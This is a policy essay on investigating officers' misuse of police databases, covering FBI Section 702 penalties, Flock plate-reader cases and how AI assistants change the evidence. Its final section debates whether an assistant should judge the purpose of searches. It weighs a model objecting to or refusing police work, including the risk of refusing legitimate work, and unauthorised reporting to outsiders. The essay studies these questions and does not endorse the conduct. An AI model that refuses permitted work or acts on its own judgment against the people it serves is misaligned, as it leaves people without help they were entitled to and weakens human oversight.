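Suppose the officer who searched for Ella Novak tells the reviewer that he looked up her mother's new boyfriend because he was worried about sending the girl home. The agency has to decide whether to believe him. If it doesn't, it must also decide whether to punish him, how to stop other officers from doing the same, and what to tell the boyfriend.

### From a flag to a finding

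Before anyone questions the officer, the reviewer should stop the system from deleting the evidence, including the whole session, the passages the assistant retrieved, the databases' own logs and the shift records. The GSA, for example, keeps raw prompts for only 30 days. If the person the officer looked up may be in danger, the agency should protect that person first and cut off the officer's access the same day.

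A log identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. In June 2013 someone used a San Francisco police sergeant's login to look up a woman in the department's records and, within minutes, to run her through state vehicle records and an FBI criminal check, according to Governing's *California’s AG Investigates Cases of Police Database Misuse*. The device used, the shift roster and the building's door records can help show who was there.

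The reviewer should ask for an explanation quickly. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that FBI staff may not remember why they ran a search weeks or months earlier. An open question, such as "What were you working on at 17:44?", works better than asking the officer whether he was worried about the girl, because that suggests an answer. If a prosecution is possible, the agency should consult a lawyer first, because a court may exclude a statement that an employee had to give to keep his job.

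Next, the reviewer compares the explanation with records that the user didn't write. This comparison was central to a case in a California State Auditor report of 1 October 2026. *‘High-ranking’ officer illegally snooped on officials with California police network* (Duara, 2026) reports that a whistleblower pointed investigators to a high-ranking officer who had used the state's police network to look up a deputy district attorney, a county supervisor and six of his employees. He also searched for his family and for 65 vehicles listed for sale online, one of which a relative later bought.

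The officer admitted "doing more than [he] should", according to The Western Journal's *California Hides Identity of 'High-Ranking' Cop Who Abused 'Confidential' State Database*. But he said he had looked up his employees' addresses and vehicles for threat assessments. Investigators found no documentation of any such assessments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California state workers were teleworking from Idaho, Tennessee and Alabama, audit finds* (2026). A formal threat assessment should leave a file, so the missing paperwork counts heavily against him. A patrol officer's sudden worry about a child might leave no record, so missing paperwork would prove much less in Ella's case.

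Once the facts are in, the agency has to classify what happened.

| Finding | What the evidence shows | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A work reason and a slip | A detective mistypes Kevin Marsh's name and opens a stranger's record | Remove the record from the case file, with no penalty |
| Negligence | A work reason, but carelessness about a rule the user had learned | An analyst looks up everyone in a victim's phone without facts about any of them | Retraining and closer supervision |
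| Deliberate misuse | A private purpose, or a knowing attempt to get round a control | The fraud investigator invents a link between his neighbour and the case | Suspension, then dismissal or referral to a prosecutor |

Some cases will stay unclear. A doubtful explanation is enough to justify retraining or a closer look at the user's other searches. Before dismissing a user, an agency should have positive evidence of misuse, such as a personal connection to the person they looked up.

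### The FBI's graduated penalties

In June 2023, the FBI introduced a formal scheme for holding staff accountable for improper Section 702 searches, after members of Congress asked what happened to staff who broke the rules. FBI lawyers look into each improper search, and the employee can explain why it seemed proper. An assistant director then consults a senior lawyer and a compliance adviser before deciding whether the employee was negligent. Since July 2024, anyone who approved the search can also face consequences.

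| Negligent incidents within 24 months | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First | The FBI suspends access until the employee has repeated all mandatory training and had individual counselling from a lawyer |
| Second | The employee also sits in on a Justice Department review of searches, and a lawyer must approve all of the employee's searches in advance for two weeks to a year |
| Third | The FBI suspends access while an assistant director reviews the employee's whole record. The employee either loses access or keeps it under a performance improvement plan |

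A third incident can also lead to a referral for possible recklessness. If the FBI suspects reckless or intentional misconduct at any point, the case goes to its Inspection Division for investigation and possible discipline.

Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 matters under this scheme and found negligence in six. Five employees had failed to apply the legal standard thoughtfully, for example by running searches that their training had described as unlikely to meet it. The sixth had labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid typing a reason. All six lost access to Section 702 data until they retrained, and none had a second negligent incident.

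By the time of the inspector general's report in October 2025, the FBI had referred only one employee to the Inspection Division. That person had wrongly marked searches about members of media organisations as not sensitive, and the division was to determine whether they had done so deliberately to avoid approval.

The many typing errors support the most favourable reading, that nearly all improper searches are honest mistakes. But that reading relies on the FBI's judgement of its own staff, which may have been lenient. The FBI excused some searches in which the user had too little evidence to connect the subject to a foreign power, a central part of the legal standard. It also treated the false label as negligence, although the employee had used it to get round a control.

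The figures don't measure how much private misuse there was, because an employee who gave a plausible but false reason might not be among the 800. They are better evidence that the FBI rarely punishes mistakes than that private misuse is rare.

Staff still feared the penalties, which some called "FISA jail" after the surveillance law, and that fear may have discouraged some proper searches. Decisions sometimes took months, partly because the FBI applied the scheme to old searches that came to light after it began. The FBI then created a fast track for people with no more than three improper searches, all caused by typing errors. An agency that screens an assistant's prompts should have a fast track from the start, because it will have many more innocent flags to clear.

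Few people seem to report themselves. In the year from April 2024, FBI field offices reported four improper searches for Americans on their own initiative, while Justice Department lawyers found 127. Many users presumably never noticed their typing errors, but an agency could easily promise not to punish users who promptly report their own mistakes.

Since October 2023, the FBI has also assessed field-office leaders on how they oversee compliance, and these assessments can affect promotions and bonuses. The inspector general couldn't determine whether the change had improved compliance.

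### Punishing the officer and repairing the control

Police in Gwinnett County, Georgia, went well beyond retraining. Investigators arrested Officer Renee Downer in May 2026 on charges of simple battery and stalking, after an internal audit found that she had used police databases to monitor a former partner. The department didn't gain access to Flock's expanded auditing system until June, so that system played no part in her arrest. On 4 September the authorities charged Derric Holmes with six counts of misusing licence plate data and Matthew Lau with one, and the department dismissed all three officers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*.

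The department also now requires officers to send a request and a justification to their direct supervisor, who decides whether the search is necessary and runs it. This makes it much harder for an officer acting alone to search for personal reasons. But it doesn't stop supervisors from doing so, and the log may show only the supervisor's name unless the software also records who asked. If an officer were using an AI assistant, the supervisor could approve each search of a sensitive database before it runs, but could hardly conduct the whole conversation for the officer.

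Gwinnett County retrained all its officers too, and cut the time it keeps plate data from 30 days to 15. A stalker with access can now see only half as much of someone's past movements. A reviewer also has only 15 days to rerun a suspicious search and see what the officer saw, so the department needs to save the results as soon as it suspects misuse.

Whether an officer faces charges depends partly on how the law defines the offence. The San Jose officer who passed a domestic violence victim's location to a relative was fired after a year-long investigation, but prosecutors didn't charge him. California's law against misusing confidential police databases doesn't cover plate-reader data, according to local reporting cited in CBS News' *San Jose police officer fired after accessing ALPR data*. His department referred the case to the state commission that licenses officers, which can end his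 career elsewhere in California. It also barred staff from opening sensitive systems on personal devices.

An agency should find out whether its own law covers an assistant before it needs to use that law. A law that lists particular databases may not cover an officer who pastes his wife's messages into an assistant.

Most known cases seem to end with internal discipline. An older Governing article reports 1,002 cases of database misuse in California over a decade, with 40 misdemeanour and 14 felony filings. Truthdig's *Police Officers Nationwide Are Using Law-Enforcement Databases Illegally for Corrupt, Personal Ends* reports the Associated Press's national findings for 2013 to 2015, which were based on patchy records. Officers and other staff who misused databases lost their jobs, resigned or were suspended more than 325 times, and received lesser discipline more than 250 times.

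Sometimes punishing individuals would not address the cause of misuse. San Francisco police found nearly 300 improper searches of their licence plate data in about a year, according to CBS News' *Audit shows San Francisco police Flock license plate camera data accessed*. A regional intelligence centre had passed its access to another organisation, whose analysts ran searches for out-of-state and federal agencies. The organisation said its analysts didn't know California law forbids such sharing. Retraining the analysts would have left the route open for others, so the police chief revoked the centre's access.

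### Why an assistant makes misuse harder to prove

An investigator reviewing a plate search knows that the officer wanted sightings of one car, but it can be less clear what someone wanted from a conversation with an assistant. Suppose a detective asks for a burglary suspect's frequent contacts, and the assistant adds an address for each one. If one of the contacts is the detective's former partner, he now has her address, and the log of prompts and tool calls should show that he didn't ask for it. If he then asks which evenings she is out, he is responsible for that request.

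The software can also cause the mistake. If the detective spells a name correctly and the assistant searches for a different one, retraining him would not fix the problem.

If an investigator asks a language model what the detective intended, the model can point out a change of subject, but any motive it suggests is a guess from the same words the investigator can read. Evidence from outside the chat, such as a protective order, a quarrel over a fence or a relative who buys one of the cars, is stronger.

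It is harder still to show what the user did with the answer. An assistant's log can record the full reply and any copying, printing or emailing inside the system, but it can't show that someone photographed the screen. The agency can examine its own laptops, but it will usually need the owner's consent or a warrant to examine a private phone. The person the user asked about may be the best witness, because she knows whether he turned up at her gym or repeated something he shouldn't have known.

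The assistant's answer may also have been wrong. If it mistook her for a woman with a fraud conviction, and the officer repeated this to her employer, the agency has to correct a false statement that isn't in any of its records.

The database log for an ordinary record search lists whose files the officer opened, but there is no such list if he pasted a year of his wife's messages into the assistant. The people affected include her and the friends who wrote to her, some of whom may appear only by first name. Software can extract the names for a reviewer to check, but finding each friend's address would require more searches about people who have already lost some privacy. The agency could tell the wife and let her decide whom else to warn. If it needs to look someone up, it should run the search under the inquiry's own case number.

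### Who should be told, and when

An agency should set its notification deadlines before it has a case, when nobody is trying to avoid embarrassment. The times below are suggestions.

| Who | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who may be in danger | At once, before the interview | What the user may know, such as a new address, and whom to call |
| The user | Once the evidence is safe | The requests in question and a chance to explain |
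| A prosecutor | As soon as a crime seems likely | The preserved log |
| Another agency whose data the user searched | Within a week | Which records, and under whose login |
| Other people affected | Within 30 days of a finding of negligence or deliberate misuse | What the user saw, what the agency has done, and how to complain |
| An outside overseer | Within 60 days, then monthly until the case closes | The finding, the penalty and the repair |
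| The public | Every year | Cases by type and outcome |

If a detective opened someone's record for ten seconds because of a typing error, the agency probably doesn't need to send that person a letter unless the information reached someone else. If the misuse was deliberate, the agency should tell the person even if there is no sign of further harm, because she may want a protective order or know of earlier incidents that the log can't show. A prosecutor might need the agency to delay the notice, but the request should be in writing and have an end date. The agency should also ask her how to reach her safely, because a letter could be seen by the person she is hiding from.

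Some officials already have a right of this kind. A 2024 law requires the FBI to promptly tell members of Congress, and congressional leaders, if it has searched Section 702 data for information about them. Other people need notice at least as much, since they have fewer ways of finding out.

The 60-day deadline for an overseer comes from California. State agencies there must report within 60 days on what they have done about a finding, then every month until they finish, according to the California State Auditor. The auditor cannot enforce its recommendations, according to FindLaw. In the case of the high-ranking officer, the published outcome was only that his agency took "appropriate personnel action". The district attorney declined to prosecute.

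California police must also tell the state's Justice Department about investigations and discipline for misuse of the police network, according to EFF. In an older article, EFF reported that two of the largest departments had failed to do so and that the responsible committee seemed to have taken no action. An overseer therefore needs to track which departments have reported and have someone pursue those that haven't.

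Telling the public what a review found is more controversial. Indiana's inspector general stopped publishing investigation summaries in 2026, according to IPM's *Indiana inspector general discontinues publication of investigative reports* (2026). The office argued that the summaries could deter witnesses and spread unproven claims about people who hadn't had a chance to respond. These are good reasons to wait for a finding and leave out names, but weaker reasons to publish no summaries at all, because Indiana's reports generally didn't name people who faced no charges. The public may now never learn of a case that leads to neither criminal nor ethics charges.

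California's auditor withheld the name of the officer's agency because state law protects his identity and naming the agency could have revealed it. As a result, residents can't tell whether the problem was in their own area. A small police force could avoid identifying an officer by combining several years of cases in one report, while still disclosing how many people were affected and whether it had told them.

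## When the agency itself approves the improper use

Discipline works only if the agency thinks the search was wrong. A case number shows that someone in the agency opened a file, but not that the investigation is legal. If a police chief orders immigration searches that the city forbids, officers will have a genuine case number for every search.

### Four combinations of official and agency

In the table, an official counts as acting within their duties if they do assigned work with no private purpose, but an official who carries out an unlawful order may still be breaking the law.

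| Official | Agency | Example | Case number | Access log | Emergency override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within duties | Within the law | A detective looks up a burglary suspect | Valid | A search that fits the case | A real emergency |
| Outside duties | Within the law | An officer looks up his ex-wife | Missing, false or borrowed | A person with no link to the case | An emergency that no call record supports |
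| Within duties | Outside the law | An officer runs the forbidden immigration searches on the chief's orders | Valid | A search that fits the case | An emergency that the chief confirms |
| Outside duties | Outside the law | An officer on that operation adds his ex-wife's new partner to it | Valid | One name that doesn't fit | An emergency that the chief would rather not question |

A reviewer who only compares log entries with case files can't tell the burglary search from the ordered immigration search. To do that, the reviewer has to know the city's rule and be free to report that the chief broke it. The officer who adds his ex-wife's new partner is also partly protected, because an inquiry into him could expose the whole operation.

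### A Texas search with a genuine case number

On 9 May 2025 a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's license plate readers for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* (Cox and Koebler, 404 Media) reported that the search covered a month of data from 83,345 cameras. Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that the search "was about her safety", saying that her family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital.

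EFF later obtained the incident report and the lead detective's sworn affidavit. They describe a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", and the affidavit doesn't mention any worried relatives. The woman's partner had called the sheriff's office more than two weeks after the abortion. Deputies collected his photographs and the packaging from the pills. They also consulted the district attorney's office, which told them that Texas law didn't allow them to charge her.

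The sergeant's report supports part of the sheriff's account. He wrote that the call made no sense to him, that he suspected the caller had hurt the woman, and that he wanted to know which city she and her children were in. But he had not been at the scene, and he wrote the report almost a month later, after the story had become national news. His report mentions a large amount of blood, but the detective's affidavit doesn't, and he didn't explain the reason he had typed. Still, his suspicion may have been right. A week after the search, the woman came to the sheriff's office and reported that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head. Her partner now faces charges over the assault.

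The sergeant may really have been worried about her while his colleagues were investigating her, but the claim that she was never under investigation is much harder to defend. According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, Flock points out that the authorities said she could not be charged. They said so only after deputies had raised the question of charging her.

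Checking the case number would not have stopped the search. The log entry included the number of the death investigation, as did the entry for an earlier search of 17,684 cameras. The case was open and the woman was at the centre of it. Flock's Langley said "everything's working as it should be" about the search. EFF thinks the search may have broken laws in Washington and Illinois, where some of the cameras were.

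The public learned of the search because the sergeant typed a candid reason for it and other police departments had their own copies of the log entry, which Johnson County could not have withheld. The entry appeared in logs from Yakima and Prosser in Washington and Mount Prospect in Illinois, whose cameras the search had covered.

A sergeant wrote part of the case record with Draft One, an Axon AI tool that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The report covers the deputies' discussion of "the legal implications of the situation" in two sentences, one on the lack of any applicable charge and one on a possible lawsuit against the company that supplied the pill. An overseer would want to know who suggested charging her, and when. The recording might show this, but the sheriff's office has refused to release it. An agency that lets an assistant summarise such discussions should keep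 the audio and give its overseers access to it.

### Plate searches for immigration enforcement

Police logs from Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches possibly linked to immigration enforcement, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Officers from around the country typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". Some were doing informal favours for federal agents.

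Illinois bars police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement, according to Reason. In Florida, state troopers willingly help ICE. A Florida state police official told the Washington Examiner in *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* that every search needs a valid reason. A Florida officer could therefore follow his own agency's rules while using Illinois data for a purpose that Illinois prohibits, and a Florida case number wouldn't determine which state's rule applies.

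It can also be unclear whether an agency approved a search. One police chief didn't know why his own officer, who was working with the Drug Enforcement Administration, had run a search, even though the log entry read "immigration violation".

404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reported that Flock responded to the disclosures by stopping outside agencies from searching cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia. This restriction works whatever reason an officer gives. Rankin and Lauer list blocking outside searches by offence type among Flock's August 2026 changes. That is more flexible but easier to evade, because an officer can choose a different offence.

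A ban may also make the log less accurate, because it gives officers a good reason not to type "immigration". Since 25 August 2026, New York has prohibited its police from cooperating with ICE on civil immigration matters, formally or informally. S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group that campaigns against such searches, found earlier entries in New York that read "Immigration (civil/administrative)". It suspects that officers hid others behind generic labels, though the patterns it cites don't prove this. The state attorney general's new enforcement office can act only on searches it can detect.

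### Searches connected with protests

EFF found hundreds of protest-related searches by more than 50 agencies in logs covering December 2024 to October 2025. Police in Beaumont, Texas, searched for two vehicles across 1,774 networks and gave the reason as "KINGS DAY PROTEST", a reference to the "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have looked for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period.

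Some of these searches were probably proper. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 of them after a tip that someone planned to harm people during protests, and an Arizona officer was looking into a threat involving rocks. The word "protest" doesn't show whether police were investigating a crime or the demonstrators.

A precise reason for a search can be just as hard to judge. Border Patrol officers searched seven times for a driver and cited the federal law against assaulting officers. He had raised his middle finger at their vehicles and then allegedly slowed down in front of one, forcing it to brake hard. He faced a federal charge. A reviewer could not tell from the log entry whether the braking or the gesture had prompted the search.

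An AI assistant's prompt log would probably reveal more about the purpose of a search than a case number does. For example, "find the van that drove at the crowd" describes a crime, but "list the cars parked near the rally" doesn't. Outsiders can use the prompts, though, only if the agency can't withhold them.

Other uses have not been shown to be unlawful, but go beyond what residents were told. EFF found 26 agencies that had searched plate-reader data over noise complaints. One was in Ridgeland, Mississippi, where the police chief had told the press that the cameras helped with cases ranging from theft to violent crime. An auditor who checks only for illegality would miss these uses, so the agency should publish its permitted purposes and have someone check the log against them.

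### Improper searches that FBI managers defended

In June 2020, FBI staff searched Section 702 data for 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder. They wanted to know whether the bureau had "any counter-terrorism derogatory information on the arrestees", but knew of no specific link to terrorism, according to the court filing quoted in Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers*. FBI representatives argued that the arrests themselves justified the searches. They used a similar argument to defend searches for people named in local homicide reports, including victims, relatives and witnesses. Justice Department lawyers disagreed.

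The surveillance court noted that the FBI had insisted, "sometimes at the management level", that improper searches were proper, National Review reported. A supervisor who shared that view would have approved the searches. A senior FBI official later blamed the protest searches on the employee's lack of understanding and said the employee had received more training, according to The Record's *FBI misused controversial surveillance tool to investigate Jan. 6 protesters*.

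The FBI also improperly searched for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Together, these cases look more like a loose reading of the rules than a campaign against one political side. Training can correct a misreading but not a deliberate policy, so the difference matters for the remedy, though it may not matter much to the people searched.

The court's opinion is dated 21 April 2022, but ODNI did not make it public until 19 May 2023, nearly three years after the protest searches (*Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*, 2023).

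### Who can overrule the agency

An auditor's independence depends on who can appoint and remove them, who pays their staff, whether they can read the log without asking permission, and whom they can tell about what they find. The FBI has several overseers, but each falls short on at least one of these points.

| Overseer | Position | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI audit office | Inside the FBI | Weekly search data and internal records | Recommend changes |
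| Justice Department lawyers | Outside the FBI, in the same department | Weekly logs that the FBI supplies | Report violations to the court |
| Inspector general | Outside the FBI, in the same department | Documents and interviews | Publish findings and recommendations |
| Surveillance court | Outside the executive branch | Mostly what the government reports | Refuse to approve the FBI's procedures |
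| Congress | Outside the executive branch | Regular reports, and notice of searches for its members | Change the law or let it expire |

Attorney General William Barr authorised the audit office in 2020 and wanted an assistant director to lead it. In March 2025, the office's staff learned that it would move into the FBI's Inspection Division and no longer have an assistant director. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over, reporting to the head of the division. When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General published its review that October, the FBI said the reorganisation was still awaiting the department's approval.

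The office was already weak. Its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. It had found candidates, but a government hiring freeze stopped it from hiring them. The contractors' agreement was due to end in 2026, and the unit had no lawyers of its own. The inspector general found the staff diligent and said it was too early to assess the effect of the move. Staff said their mission hadn't changed. Still, an auditor two levels below the director will find it harder to tell him that his managers are wrong.

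Because of these limits, the inspector general recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers keep reviewing every search for an American. The 2024 law required these reviews only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. The lawyers had also said they might reconsider their schedule for checking searches labelled as foreign, depending on staffing and other demands.

Courts are more independent but know less. Goitein (2026), who wants a warrant requirement for these searches, told the Senate that the surveillance court still hears only from the government in too many cases. The 2024 law also limited the issues that outside lawyers may raise in that court and favoured former government staff as those lawyers. From 2018 to 2024 the FBI needed a warrant before reading Americans' data in some criminal investigations, and she says it never complied. A legal requirement for a judge's approval is therefore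 not enough, and the software should refuse to open the data until the court's own system confirms the order.

Notice to legislators reaches few of the people affected. In 2022 one FBI analyst ran overly broad searches for a US senator and a state senator. Another employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a police chief, according to Axios' *FBI improperly searched U.S. senator's name in database, court finds* (2023). No public evidence suggests that managers ordered either search. The Record reported that the FBI told the US senator but not the state senator or the judge. The 2024 notice rule wouldn't have covered those two either. If an agency approved the search itself, an outside overseer should send the notice, because the agency has a strong incentive to delay it.

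The same law bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches or batches. This makes it harder for a minister or White House aide to order a search for an opponent's name. But political leaders can still influence who holds the senior career posts and what those people investigate. Because the FBI keeps no record of refused requests, outsiders can't tell whether an approver ever resisted pressure.

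Copies held elsewhere exposed the Texas search, but they existed only because Flock's network happened to create them. According to Have I Been Flocked?, Flock has since removed details from the logs that other police departments see, and it lets agencies remove the reason and case number from their public logs. An AI assistant that searches one agency's own files may leave no record outside that agency. The agency would have to send copies deliberately, for example to a city auditor whom the council appoints and the police chief can't dismiss. To judge whether a purpose was lawful, the auditor needs the readable prompts and reasons, not just their hashes.

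### Should the assistant judge the purpose?

An unlawful programme usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or complain. An assistant that does the work of twenty analysts leaves fewer people to object, which is the best argument for letting the model object instead.

A model can recognize improper use most reliably when software gives it verified facts. Suppose the records system lists a case as fraud, but every interview in the file concerns the suspect's immigration status, and the city's rules forbid immigration searches. Software that checks only the offence code would allow a search in that case. A model that reads the file could point out the mismatch and ask for an explanation.

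The model can't verify a claim that someone only types, such as a statement from the chief's staff, written on his orders, that the driver is wanted for robbery. It could also object when it shouldn't. In the Texas case, a model might have refused to look for a woman in a death investigation over an abortion. But she may have been in danger from the man who reported her, and a refusal could have delayed help. The model would have had to decide within hours of the call, without the affidavit or her own account.

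Another objection is that by training a model to refuse certain police work, a private company sets a rule for public officials whom it didn't elect and doesn't answer to. A single rule also fits badly because Florida encourages practices that Illinois forbids. And an agency that dislikes the refusals can buy a different model, so they offer little protection against a determined agency.

The developers' published rules leave the model a limited role. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It also acknowledges that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to. Claude may raise concerns or decline, but for now Anthropic wants it to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. The constitution covers general-access models, so a specialised government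 model may follow different rules.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate. It also tells them not to act as enforcers of laws or morality. Neither company's document makes the model responsible for auditing the agency that uses it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have set different terms for government use. Anthropic has let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis while still banning domestic surveillance. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to permit all lawful uses because it wanted to keep limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its Pentagon agreement, then added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Both companies revise these terms, so an agency's overseers should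 check which version is in the agency's contract.

The effect of a limit based on lawfulness depends on who interprets the law. The FBI thought its searches for arrested protesters were lawful, and a model that followed the FBI's interpretation would have run them.

An agency can divide the checks between ordinary software and the model so that little depends on the model's output. The software should block any use that a legislature or city council has banned. If the model detects a mismatch that the software can't, it should prompt the user to explain it, and both the agency and the outside auditor should receive the question and answer. In most such cases the search can then continue, since the model may be wrong.

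Outright refusal suits plainly improper requests, such as one for a list of the mayor's critics at a rally with their home addresses. Staff could still compile that list by hand, but someone would have to agree to do it. Before relying on these safeguards, the auditor should test the model on old case files, including proper searches such as those into threats against protesters, and count how often it objects to legitimate work.
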